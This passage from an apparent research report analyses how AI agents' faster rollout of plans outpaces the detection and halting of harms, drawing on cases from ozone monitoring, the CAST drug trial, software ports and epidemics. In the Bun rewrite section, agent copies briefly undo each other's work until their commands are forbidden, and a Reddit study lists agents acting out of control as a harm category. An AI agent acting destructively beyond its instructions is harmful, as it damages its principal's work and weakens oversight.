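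Most of the delay had other causes. Computers were slow and NASA had no digital links to carry the data, so processing ran almost nine months behind, and the team did not see the October 1983 readings until June 1984. They then checked the readings against a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had recorded about twice as much ozone. The station's figures were wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake. The British readings from Halley Bay would have supported the satellite data, but they were not in the shared archive. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low values, but his letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite instruments.

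The NASA team confirmed its findings with the South Pole's readings for October 1984 and submitted a summary that December. According to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*, the British had also hesitated, fearing that their measurements were wrong, and published only after even larger drops in 1983 and 1984.

Much of this delay would be avoidable now. Faster computers alone would have removed the nine-month backlog, and an AI system could have compared the stations' records and forwarded Shanklin's letter to the right team. If the British and American readings had been compared in late 1983, scientists might have recognised the hole about eighteen months earlier. But the hole opens only in the Antarctic spring, so a team that distrusted one October's figures would still have had to wait a year for the next.

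People can also report damage themselves. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the discussion site Reddit for harms from AI products. From 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026, the model picked out 575,000 and sorted them into 12 categories, such as false answers, privacy violations and agents acting out of control. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a popular chatbot model, in August 2025, soon brought it back, and retired it for good in February 2026. Each withdrawal brought a surge of posts from grieving users that was visible in the data within days. Rowe and colleagues say their method shortens the detection of harms "from months to days".

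A test of the filter used 100 posts, 50 that it had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Its precision was 0.70, so 15 of the accepted posts were not about AI harms. Its recall was 0.97, which implies that it had wrongly rejected one post. In the full data, though, the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. If it wrongly rejected one in fifty of those as well, it missed around 100,000 relevant posts and found only about four-fifths of the total. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single error, but the true recall is probably below 0.97.

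A more basic limit is that the method cannot detect a harm until somebody writes about it. Over 70 per cent of the posts described harm to the writer, and society-wide problems such as the concentration of power came up too rarely to form a category. A carpenter sawing asbestos board in 1960 would probably have had no symptoms to report. Tanzania's resettled farmers had many complaints, and a system like this could have carried them to the capital within days, but the government would still have had to believe them.

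### Warnings before a tipping point

A system close to a threshold often recovers slowly from small disturbances, much as a ball rolls back more slowly in a shallow bowl than in a steep one. Scientists call this *critical slowing down*. It can give a warning even when nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

In the simplest method, an analyst takes a regular series of measurements, such as sea temperatures, and estimates how much of each deviation from normal carries over to the next:

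next deviation = φ × current deviation + noise, where φ = e^(−αΔ)

Here α is the rate of recovery and Δ is the time between measurements. With yearly measurements, a recovery rate of 1 per year gives a φ of about 0.37. If the rate falls to 0.1, φ rises to about 0.90. At the threshold, α reaches zero and φ reaches 1, so a steady rise in φ suggests that the system is losing stability.

According to Du Plessis and colleagues, this works only if the pressure on the system changes slowly and in a consistent direction, the random disturbances are small, and the record is long and accurate. A fast rollout violates the first condition. If people change a system's surroundings faster than it can adjust, it may collapse without reaching the point at which slow pressure would have tipped it. The standard signals do not detect this *rate-induced tipping*, according to *Anticipating AMOC transitions via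 deep learning* (2025). Faster execution could therefore prevent the usual warning from appearing, as well as leave less time to act on any warning that does appear.

Deep learning offers a partial answer. The 2025 work trained neural networks on simulated ocean data to estimate the probability of collapse from a single record, even when slow pressure, rapid change and random noise combined. Du Plessis and colleagues find that such models can give earlier warning than the standard signals, with fewer mistakes on systems like those in their training data. The models are still prone to false alarms on unfamiliar systems, though newer methods have performed reasonably well on types of tipping absent from their training data.

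Warnings about rapid change also depend on knowing how the pressure will change. This might be easier to predict for a plan than for the climate, because a ministry knows how many canals it intends to open next year.

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when collapses are rare. Suppose it monitors 1,000 projects, of which 10 are heading for a collapse. If it catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it gives 9 correct warnings and about 50 false ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how people respond to a warning. An extra soil survey at 59 sites might be well worth paying for, but few governments would cancel 59 projects to prevent 9 collapses. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that nobody needs a warning to take a precaution that costs nothing, and leaving the outlets open at Sanmenxia was nearly free.

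### Early measures in place of late outcomes

Doctors often judge a cancer treatment by the size of the tumour because survival takes too long to observe. Statisticians call such an early stand-in a *surrogate*. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one forecast.

They use two sets of data. The first is an experiment in which some people join a programme and others do not, and researchers see only the early results. The second is a set of older records that show both early results and late outcomes, but not who joined the programme. From the older records, researchers estimate the *surrogate index*, which is the average late outcome for people with given early results and a given background:

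surrogate index = E[late outcome | early results, background]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The predicted long-term effect is the average difference in the index between people who joined the programme and people who did not.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The predicted rise in the chance of finishing school is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

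The forecast is valid only if the experiment compares similar people, the link between early and late results is the same in both sets of data, and the programme affects the late outcome only through the early results. The last of these is the key assumption, called *surrogacy* and written W ⊥ Y | S, X. It means that once researchers know a person's early results (S) and background (X), knowing whether she joined the programme (W) adds no information about her late outcome (Y). If small classes also taught children persistence that the tests did not measure, the forecast would miss part of the effect. Researchers cannot check surrogacy with these two sets of data, because neither contains both the programme and the late outcome.

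The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tried it on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the late results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three others. With data from the first eighteen months, they came close to the nine-year effect on employment. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a company's predictions after the first month were indistinguishable from the actual effect on its revenue over eighteen months.

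The results were more mixed at Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared decisions based on the index with decisions based on two months of data. Of the changes that passed using the index, 79 per cent also passed using the two-month data. But the index missed 35 per cent of the changes that passed using the two-month data.

Some attempts have failed badly. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, where researchers also tried many ways of estimating the long-term effect from ordinary user records, without using the experiment. These estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

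### The CAST trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into a fatal rhythm disturbance, so it seemed that drugs that suppressed them would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this idea. The researchers selected patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded on the early measure. They gave 755 of these patients either encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991) reports the deaths after an average of ten months.

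| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The researchers stopped using both drugs early. A later trial of a third drug also ended early, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

Adding more early measures would not have helped much. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were equally common in both groups, and in 1991 nobody knew how the drugs were killing people. An AI system continuously monitoring all these measures would probably have found nothing wrong until it compared the deaths. The drugs affected survival in some way other than through the extra beats.

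Accounts differ on how much warning doctors had. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) states that the drug companies' earlier records on more than 3,000 patients showed no sign of the danger. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* says that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to dangerous rhythms, particularly in people with heart disease. Without a placebo group, though, a doctor could easily have blamed each death on the original heart attack.

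Doctors may also have drawn too broad a lesson from CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they applied its results to kinds of heart disease the trial had not covered. Harms and benefits found in one group of patients may not occur in another.

### Which lags can shrink?

The detection lag can shrink most where people already have the evidence but haven't processed it, compared it or passed it on. There, AI may cut the delay by months or years. The ozone case suggests a cut of about eighteen months, which would matter a great deal for a plan that takes three years but very little for one that AI agents finish in a month.

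Saving more time requires a forecast that people with authority accept before the damage occurs. Huang's 1957 forecast for Sanmenxia was correct, but the detection lag continued until the silt convinced the authorities. Officials may find an AI system's forecast easier to dismiss than a field of dead wheat, so some of the time AI saves in finding a harm could be spent arguing about it. An earlier forecast also doesn't shorten the response lag by itself, because ministries still have to cancel contracts and find other work for the people involved.

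Forecasts are weakest for new kinds of plan because most of these methods rely at least partly on records of similar cases. The surrogate index needs data on people whose late outcomes are already known. Deep-learning warnings are less reliable on systems unlike those in their training data. NASA's monitoring software compared new readings with profiles that scientists had built from old ones. A model based on physics can forecast further beyond past cases, but only if its builders know which processes matter. The platform experts in Sigerson and colleagues' review say that in their field, too, simple early measures can perform poorly for new products and radical changes.

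Novelty is a matter of degree, since many new plans combine familiar parts. An irrigation ministry can learn from fields that irrigation has made salty in other countries, even if AI agents have never dug a canal. A ministry that used AI agents to reorganise every school in the country around AI tutors would have much less evidence to learn from, because nobody would yet have grown up with such a school. It could measure test scores within a year, but it would have to wait twenty-four years to see how the first six-year-old pupils were doing at thirty.

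## Which parts of carrying out a plan do AI agents speed up?

In the irrigation example, AI agents finished ten years of canal-building in two. Nobody seems to have measured a fivefold speed-up on a real construction project. The measurements from 2025 and 2026 come mostly from office work, especially programming, but an irrigation scheme also needs permits, pumps, diggers and farmers who want the water.

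### Software

Bun is a program that developers use to run JavaScript, the main language of web pages. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, tried it on three files, and then had up to 64 copies of the model work on all 1,448. At least two other copies reviewed each piece of code, looking only for reasons it would fail. Two minutes into the first full run, the copies began undoing each other's work, and he had to forbid the commands responsible. Bun already had a set of tests with more than a million automatic checks, so the agents could find out at any time whether the new program behaved like the old one.

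The job took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the agents roughly 33 times faster in calendar time. But that year is only an estimate, and he says he would never have attempted the port by hand. The 11 days also end when he merged the new code into the main version. Users of Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on Bun, received it 34 days later, on 17 June, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). If a port written by hand had needed the same 34 days of checking, the whole job would have taken 399 days without agents and 45 with them, making the agents about nine times faster.

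GitHub, the code-hosting company, took about 14.5 weeks to rewrite the software that runs its own coding agent, and the rewrite came to more than 800,000 lines (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). Headlines credited one engineer, but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's teammates built connecting software and reviewed the work. Toub estimated that a whole team without agents would have needed a year or two, as Engineer's Codex (2026) reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, which implies a speed-up of 3.6 to 7.2 times. The saving in labour was probably much larger, since Toub spent only about three weeks of his own time. GitHub was slower than Bun partly because it chose to replace one component at a time, shipping 135 releases along the way.

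Both projects suited agents unusually well. Engineer's Codex notes that the old program serves as the specification for a rewrite, while people building new software often have to discover what they want by trial and error. A ministry planning its first irrigation district is in the same position as people building new software.

Controlled experiments show smaller speed-ups. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, and it compared a new model with an older one, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger.

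### What METR's time horizon measures

METR is better known for its *time horizon*, which people often mistake for a measure of speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve for each agent, roughly of this form:

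chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at a task that takes an expert 40 hours, an 80 per cent chance at a 10-hour task and a 20 per cent chance at a 160-hour task.

The horizon indicates which jobs a principal can hand to an agent, not how long the agent takes. METR does not publish exact times, because they depend on who is running the model and how, but says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon may understate what agents can do in a large plan, because METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Filing ten thousand similar land permits therefore counts as a short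 task repeated many times, and agents can do the filings in parallel.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. The update also added tasks that need judgement, and the models did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

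Statisticians trust the trend in AI time horizons more than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the early progress from three minutes to thirty was much easier than the later step from thirty minutes to five hours.

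The larger doubt is whether agents perform as well on real jobs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models some of its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's, so a projection of 40 hours would mean about one hour of real work. If agents improved as fast on real work as on the benchmark, they would reach the projected level in about a year and a half, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the projections between June and October.

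### Rules, permits and purchasing

Governments have begun to use AI on the paperwork that precedes a project. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini. Staff heard that the model could produce a draft in 20 minutes, and the department aimed to get from an idea to a text ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel told them, "We want good enough." The 30-day target covers only part of the process. After the review, an agency must normally publish the draft, take public comments, often for 30 or 60 days, and answer the important ones.

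The best-measured speed-up in planning permission is for a narrow task, digitising old records and maps. In June 2025 the British government announced trials of Extract, an AI tool that took three minutes per record, 20 to 40 times faster than the one to two hours it takes by hand. Planning officers need those records, but they spend much of the time on an application consulting neighbours, negotiating changes and waiting for committees to meet.

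Environmental reviews also involve waits that no drafting tool can remove. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that full reviews of major US projects finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. AI can search earlier reviews and sort thousands of public comments, which used to take a lot of staff time. But some wildlife surveys can only be done at certain times of year. In England, ecologists watch for bats leaving their roosts between May and September, so a developer who misses that window has to wait until the next spring. If US reviews have become faster recently, it will be hard to credit AI, because a 2023 law set a two-year deadline for most full reviews.

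Opponents of a project can use the same tools. In November 2025 the Guardian reported on Objector, a British service that uses AI to write objections to planning applications. If officials have to read and answer ten times as many objections, permits could take longer, at least until officials use AI to answer the objections.

Purchasing has fewer published figures. An agent might compare a hundred bids for irrigation pumps in an afternoon, but a factory with a nine-month backlog will still take nine months to deliver them.

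### Persuasion, building and uptake

AI systems can argue fairly well with many people at once. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with about 77,000 people in Britain, in which a conversation with an AI model changed opinions roughly 40 to 50 per cent more than a short written message did. The experiments measured opinions after one conversation about politics, so they don't show how long a village would take to agree to a canal across its fields. People who have to give up land usually want to negotiate over it, and they may want to see whether the neighbours got paid.

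There is no good measurement yet of how much AI agents speed up physical work. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, finds that robots running on general AI models are still largely in research, pilots or early commercial use. Factories have many older robots, 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide in 2024, but engineers build most of them for one narrow task. Work on a muddy canal site requires machines that can handle unexpected conditions, so for now diggers and drivers limit the pace there, as tractors and settlers did on the steppe.

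People can start using something very quickly when they need only a phone. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's Muse agent within a month and a half of its launch in September 2026. That figure measures how quickly people took up an agent, not how much agents speed up the uptake of other things, and opening an account doesn't mean trusting the agent to pay the rent. But a company with millions of such accounts can change what all those agents do within a day, whereas farmers can't start using a new canal until the next growing season.

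| Stage | Best figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1.8 times faster, on one research task | People with a newer and an older AI model |
| Rules and permits | 20 to 40 times | Digitising one planning record by AI and by hand |
| Procurement | No good figure | |
| Software | About 33 times (Bun); 3.6 to 7.2 (GitHub) | Calendar time and an engineer's estimate without agents |
| Persuasion and coordination | 40 to 50 per cent more persuasive, with no figure for time | An AI conversation and a written message |
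| Physical work | No good figure for general-purpose robots | |
| Uptake | 10 million accounts in a month and a half | Nothing; it is a rate of adoption |

### Amdahl's law

These figures can't simply be averaged. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest soon takes up most of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a project. If agents make a share p of the original time k times faster, the speed-up factor for the whole project is

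s = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a project takes ten years and 40 per cent of that is office work. If agents do the office work ten times faster, it takes 0.4 years instead of four. The other six years do not change, so the project takes 6.4 years and s is about 1.6. Even if the office work took no time, the project would still take six years.

| Share of time that agents speed up | Project length if that share goes 10 times faster | Project length if that share takes no time |
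|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.4 years | 6 years |
| 70% | 3.7 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1 year |

Agents that work ten times faster would have to speed up 89 per cent of the project to reach the factor of five in the irrigation example. That share is plausible for a new benefits system but not yet for a canal. Better models can raise p, the share of the work that agents speed up, because a longer time horizon lets a principal hand over more of it. They can also raise k, the number of times faster that agents work. If p starts at 40 per cent and k at ten, raising k to a hundred saves only about four months, while raising p to 70 per cent saves nearly three years.

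The shares in the formula are shares of calendar time, not of wages or effort. If clerks prepare next year's contracts while this year's concrete sets, faster clerks save no calendar time. But if a crew stands idle for a month because it lacks a signature that takes five minutes of office work, an agent that gets the signature on time saves the whole month.

The order of the work also matters, because the rollout time (T) starts only when somebody begins to implement the plan. Suppose three of the four years of office work come before the first canal and the fourth is spread over the seven years of digging. Agents then cut the project from 10 years to 6.4, but they cut T only from 7 years to 6.1. Most of the time they save is in preparation. Shortening preparation has its own drawback, since it gives critics such as Huang Wanli less time to speak, but it does little to make the canals spread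 faster than the salt.

Robots would change the result much more. If they only halved the six years of physical work, the ten-year project would take 3.4 years, nearly three times as fast overall. Some waits would remain, because concrete has to harden and crops have to grow.

### Do AI companies themselves move faster?

Agents should be most likely to speed up a whole organisation at an AI company, where nearly all the work happens on computers, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind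 credited that to more computing power and organisational investment.

One explanation is Amdahl's law, under which the steps that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. If writing code took up 30 per cent of the time needed to improve a model, making it instant would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.4, and less if reviewers then had more code to read. Experiments that wait for computing power would take as long as before.

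In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements may be compatible, since AI could be doing much of the work that keeps progress on its old trend, or its contribution could have grown in the weeks between them. But the October report is the better evidence on speed because it was based on an index. A heavily redacted METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. Even a doubling is far below the factor of 33 that agents achieved on Bun.

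### Will physical industry speed up too?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, because new methods become useful products only gradually, and people and organisations then take years to change how they work. Their best example is electric power. Factory owners gained little from replacing a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came decades later, once they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and managers demand proof in those areas.

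In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI able to do all mental work could enormously speed up physical industry. The AI could first direct human workers, for example by telling an untrained person step by step how to repair a pump. Davidson and Hadshar think this might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the manual work and build more robots, at first doubling in number about once a year.

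They disagree mainly about what slows physical work. If it is a shortage of skill and good management, AI could relieve much of that shortage before robots are capable. If it is the time people need to reorganise, get permission and learn to trust a new method, better instructions will help less. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) lean towards the second view in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They warn that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI, but add that rapid progress could also push governments into reforms.

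So far, the evidence on physical work supports Narayanan and Kapoor's slow view. But today's slow construction doesn't refute Davidson and Hadshar's argument, which depends on AI that can do all mental work, and that does not exist yet. The slow view looks weaker on software. Engineer's Codex lists rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord, GitHub and Bun from a span of a few months, all of a kind that companies used to avoid.

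Liu suggests that both sides could be right at different stages. Companies would install general-purpose robots slowly, because each site needs money, safety certificates and new ways of working. Once the robots were in place, a software update could give all of them a new ability at once. A government that had spent fifteen years equipping its farms with such robots could then order them to plough a steppe in one season, so their slow installation would have given no protection.

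Some plans need no robots, little building and no voluntary participation, such as when a government changes who qualifies for a disability payment or a bank changes how it scores loans. Agents could rewrite the rules, reassess every case and send out the letters within days, but a family wrongly refused the disability payment might not fall behind on the rent for months.

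## How does faster rollout change the damage done before anyone can stop?

A first estimate of how much of a flawed plan AI agents will complete before somebody stops it needs only the rollout time (T), the stopping delay (D) and the speed-up factor (s). The formula is this report's own calculation rather than a published result, but it follows directly from the definitions.

### A steady rollout

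At a steady pace, a plan that takes T years is D/T complete after D years. If agents work s times faster, the rollout takes T/s years, and the same delay covers s times as much of the plan, up to the whole of it:

committed share = min(1, sD/T)

The irrigation ministry had a ten-year rollout and a seven-year stopping delay, so its committed share was 70 per cent. With agents working five times faster, sD/T is 3.5, so they could have finished the plan three and a half times over before the ministry reacted.

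| Plan | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 20 years, D = 5 years | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| T = 4 years, D = 5 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| T = 20 years, D = 0.1 years (about five weeks) | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

A fourfold speed-up takes the plan in the top row from a quarter complete to fully complete. Speed makes no difference to the four-year plan and little to the plan with a five-week delay, which still halts with 95 per cent of the work undone.

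Speed matters most when the delay before people can stop a plan is between T/s and T, where T is the plan's original length and s is the speed-up. People would then stop the slow version partway, but AI agents would finish the fast version first. For a twenty-year plan carried out ten times faster, this range is two to twenty years. Soil damage that takes six years to appear falls within it. Mesothelioma takes at least thirty years to appear, so even the slow version would be finished before anyone saw the harm.

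The committed share rises most when D equals T/s. In the twenty-year plan with a two-year delay, a tenfold speed-up raises the share from 10 to 100 per cent. The increase gets gradually smaller as the delay gets shorter or longer. With a one-year delay, the share rises from 5 to 50 per cent, and with a fifteen-year delay, it rises from 75 to 100. Even a small share can mean many people. If the plan with the five-week delay covered 20 million households, the same speed-up would raise the number exposed before the halt from 100,000 to a million.

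Because s multiplies D in the formula, making the work ten times faster has the same effect on the committed share as making everybody ten times slower to notice and react. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly compares a tenfold acceleration in technological progress to a century in which technology changed at its usual pace but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It concludes that people would struggle to make decisions fast enough, but not that faster progress would be worse overall.

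A high committed share does harm only if the plan is bad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that safeguards do not necessarily fail when AI systems change faster than institutions can respond. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, and an operator can postpone deployment.

Few rollouts are perfectly steady, though some come close. By Siegelbaum's figures, Soviet farms ploughed 58 per cent of the two-year total in the first year, compared with 50 per cent at a steady pace. The committed share will be higher than the formula predicts if a plan starts with its largest projects, and lower if it starts with small trials.

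### When damage depends on scale or speed

The formula also assumes that the stopping delay stays the same at any speed. This is wrong for harms that begin only after a plan has reached a certain size. A few leaking canals might not raise the groundwater, for instance, but a thousand might. Suppose the damage begins when a share c of the plan is complete, and another L years pass before the halt. Then

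committed share = min(1, c + sL/T)

In a twenty-year plan where c is 10 per cent and L is three years, the canals reach 10 per cent after two years at the original pace. The halt comes three years later, with 25 per cent complete, as in the top row of the table. At four times the speed, the committed share is 70 per cent instead of 100, because the damage begins after six months. Agents would have to work at six times the original pace to finish the plan before the halt. Faster rollout has an advantage here because it brings forward the first sign of any harm that people can discover only by carrying out more of the plan.

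Rate-induced tipping causes a different error, because the damage then depends on how fast people make a change, as well as on how much they change. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, define the average rate of a change Δv over a time Δt as

R = |Δv| / Δt

The simplest systems have a critical rate of change, and any faster change causes a collapse. Similarly, if you slide a bowl slowly, a ball inside it rolls along at the bottom, but if you jerk the bowl far enough, the ball ends up outside. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, found this behaviour in a simple model of the Earth's energy balance. The model could tip even without random shocks.

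For such harms, the committed share understates the damage that speed adds. A wetland might survive if the surrounding land were drained over twenty years but die if agents drained that land in five. The fast scheme could kill the wetland with only some of the drains in place, even if the slow one would do little damage when complete.

The critical rate is not always a sharp threshold. Hastings and colleagues note that in systems that fluctuate, the outcome can depend on when the change arrives, and a faster change is occasionally safer than a slower one. They also point out that an ecosystem can take a long time to collapse after it has tipped, which sometimes leaves time to rescue it.

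### Rollouts that double

New software often spreads by repeated doubling, at least at first. If a plan's extent doubles every d years, then during a stopping delay of D years it grows by a factor of

2^(D/d)

With a three-year delay, a plan that doubles in size every year becomes eight times as large before the halt. If it doubles every three months, it becomes 4,096 times as large. The fourfold speed-up therefore makes the plan 512 times as large at the halt as it would otherwise have been, whereas it would make a steady rollout at most four times as large. Speeding up a steady rollout by a factor of s multiplies its extent by s, but the same speed-up raises the growth factor of a doubling rollout to the power s, which in this example turns 8 into 8⁴, or 4,096.

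A rollout stops growing once it has reached every site. Suppose a government plans to install an AI system in 1,000 benefit offices, starting with one, and the plan is halted after three years. If the number of offices doubles every year, the system will have reached only eight by then. If the number doubles every three months, the system will have reached all 1,000 after about two and a half years, half a year before the halt.

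Fast doubling also makes damage harder to notice, because most of the sites are new. If damage takes three years to appear and the number of sites doubles every year, about one site in eight is old enough to show it. If the number doubles every three months, only about one in 4,096 is. In the second case, an inspector who visited a hundred sites at random would probably find nothing wrong, even if all of them were going to fail.

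The first wave of Covid-19 in Europe provides a check on this arithmetic. *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* (Dye, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) fitted curves to weekly deaths in 24 countries and found that deaths at first doubled every 2.5 days on average. Governments imposed lockdowns an average of nine days after the first death. The formula gives twelvefold growth over that delay, and the paper's estimate is more than tenfold.

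The countries with fewer deaths had smaller populations and had locked down earlier, but their epidemics had not been slower. After allowing for population, a country with ten times as many deaths at lockdown had just under five times as many in total, rather than the ten times that simple doubling would suggest.

*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* puts England's first wave at about 48,600 deaths. Its model gives 25,600 deaths (plausible range 15,900 to 38,400) for a lockdown one week earlier and 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700) for a lockdown one week later. A three-day doubling time would have produced a fivefold difference for each week, so the formula overstates the effect of delay here, perhaps because growth was already slowing before the lockdown. An extra week would have increased deaths by an estimated 117 per cent in London and 248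 per cent in the North East and Yorkshire. Delay generally increased deaths by a larger percentage in regions where the epidemic was less established, since they had more growth still to prevent.

### Waiting for a drought

When a plan's damage needs a trigger, how long it takes to stop the plan depends partly on luck. On the ploughed steppe, the trigger was drought. The windblown soil also destroyed crops where it landed, according to San José State University's history of the campaign.

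Suppose each year has a 20 per cent chance of drought, independent of other years. The chance of no drought during an n-year rollout is 0.8^n. For a ten-year rollout this is 11 per cent, so a drought will very probably occur before the plan is complete. For a two-year rollout it is 64 per cent.

| Rollout time | Chance of no drought during rollout | Average committed share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 11% | 45% |
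| 5 years | 33% | 67% |
| 2 years | 64% | 90% |
| 1 year | 80% | 100% |

The last column assumes that officials halt the plan at the end of the first drought year. This is a generous assumption, because ploughing on the steppe continued after a drought in the second season.

Real droughts also come in runs. If one dry year makes another more likely and the long-run average is still one year in five, a two-year rollout has more than a 64 per cent chance of avoiding drought. But a plan that covers several climates gets more tests each year. In five regions with independent weather, a two-year rollout has ten chances of a drought, and the chance of avoiding them all falls back to 11 per cent. The extra information helps only if officials treat a failure in one region as a warning for the others.

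### Delay counted in decisions

For an agent that makes many small decisions, the number it makes before learning the result of the first can be more informative than the delay in years:

decisions made without feedback = decisions per year × years of delay

If an official sets the water level in a canal once a week and each setting takes a year to affect the crops, she makes 52 decisions before she sees the result of the first. An agent that adjusts the level every minute makes 525,600 in that same year.

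In *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026) measure delay by the number of past decisions still awaiting a result, which they call the *backlog*. Their example is a system that recommends content to people as they arrive. The system receives a user's clicks only after her visit ends, and by then it has already chosen content for many others.

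Their work belongs to *online learning*, the mathematical study of learners that make repeated decisions and improve as results arrive. Researchers judge such a learner by its *regret*, which is its total loss minus the total loss from always choosing the single best option. If a farm agent loses 140 tonnes of crops over several seasons and the best fixed watering rule would have lost 100, its regret is 40 tonnes.

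### What the theory of delayed feedback proves

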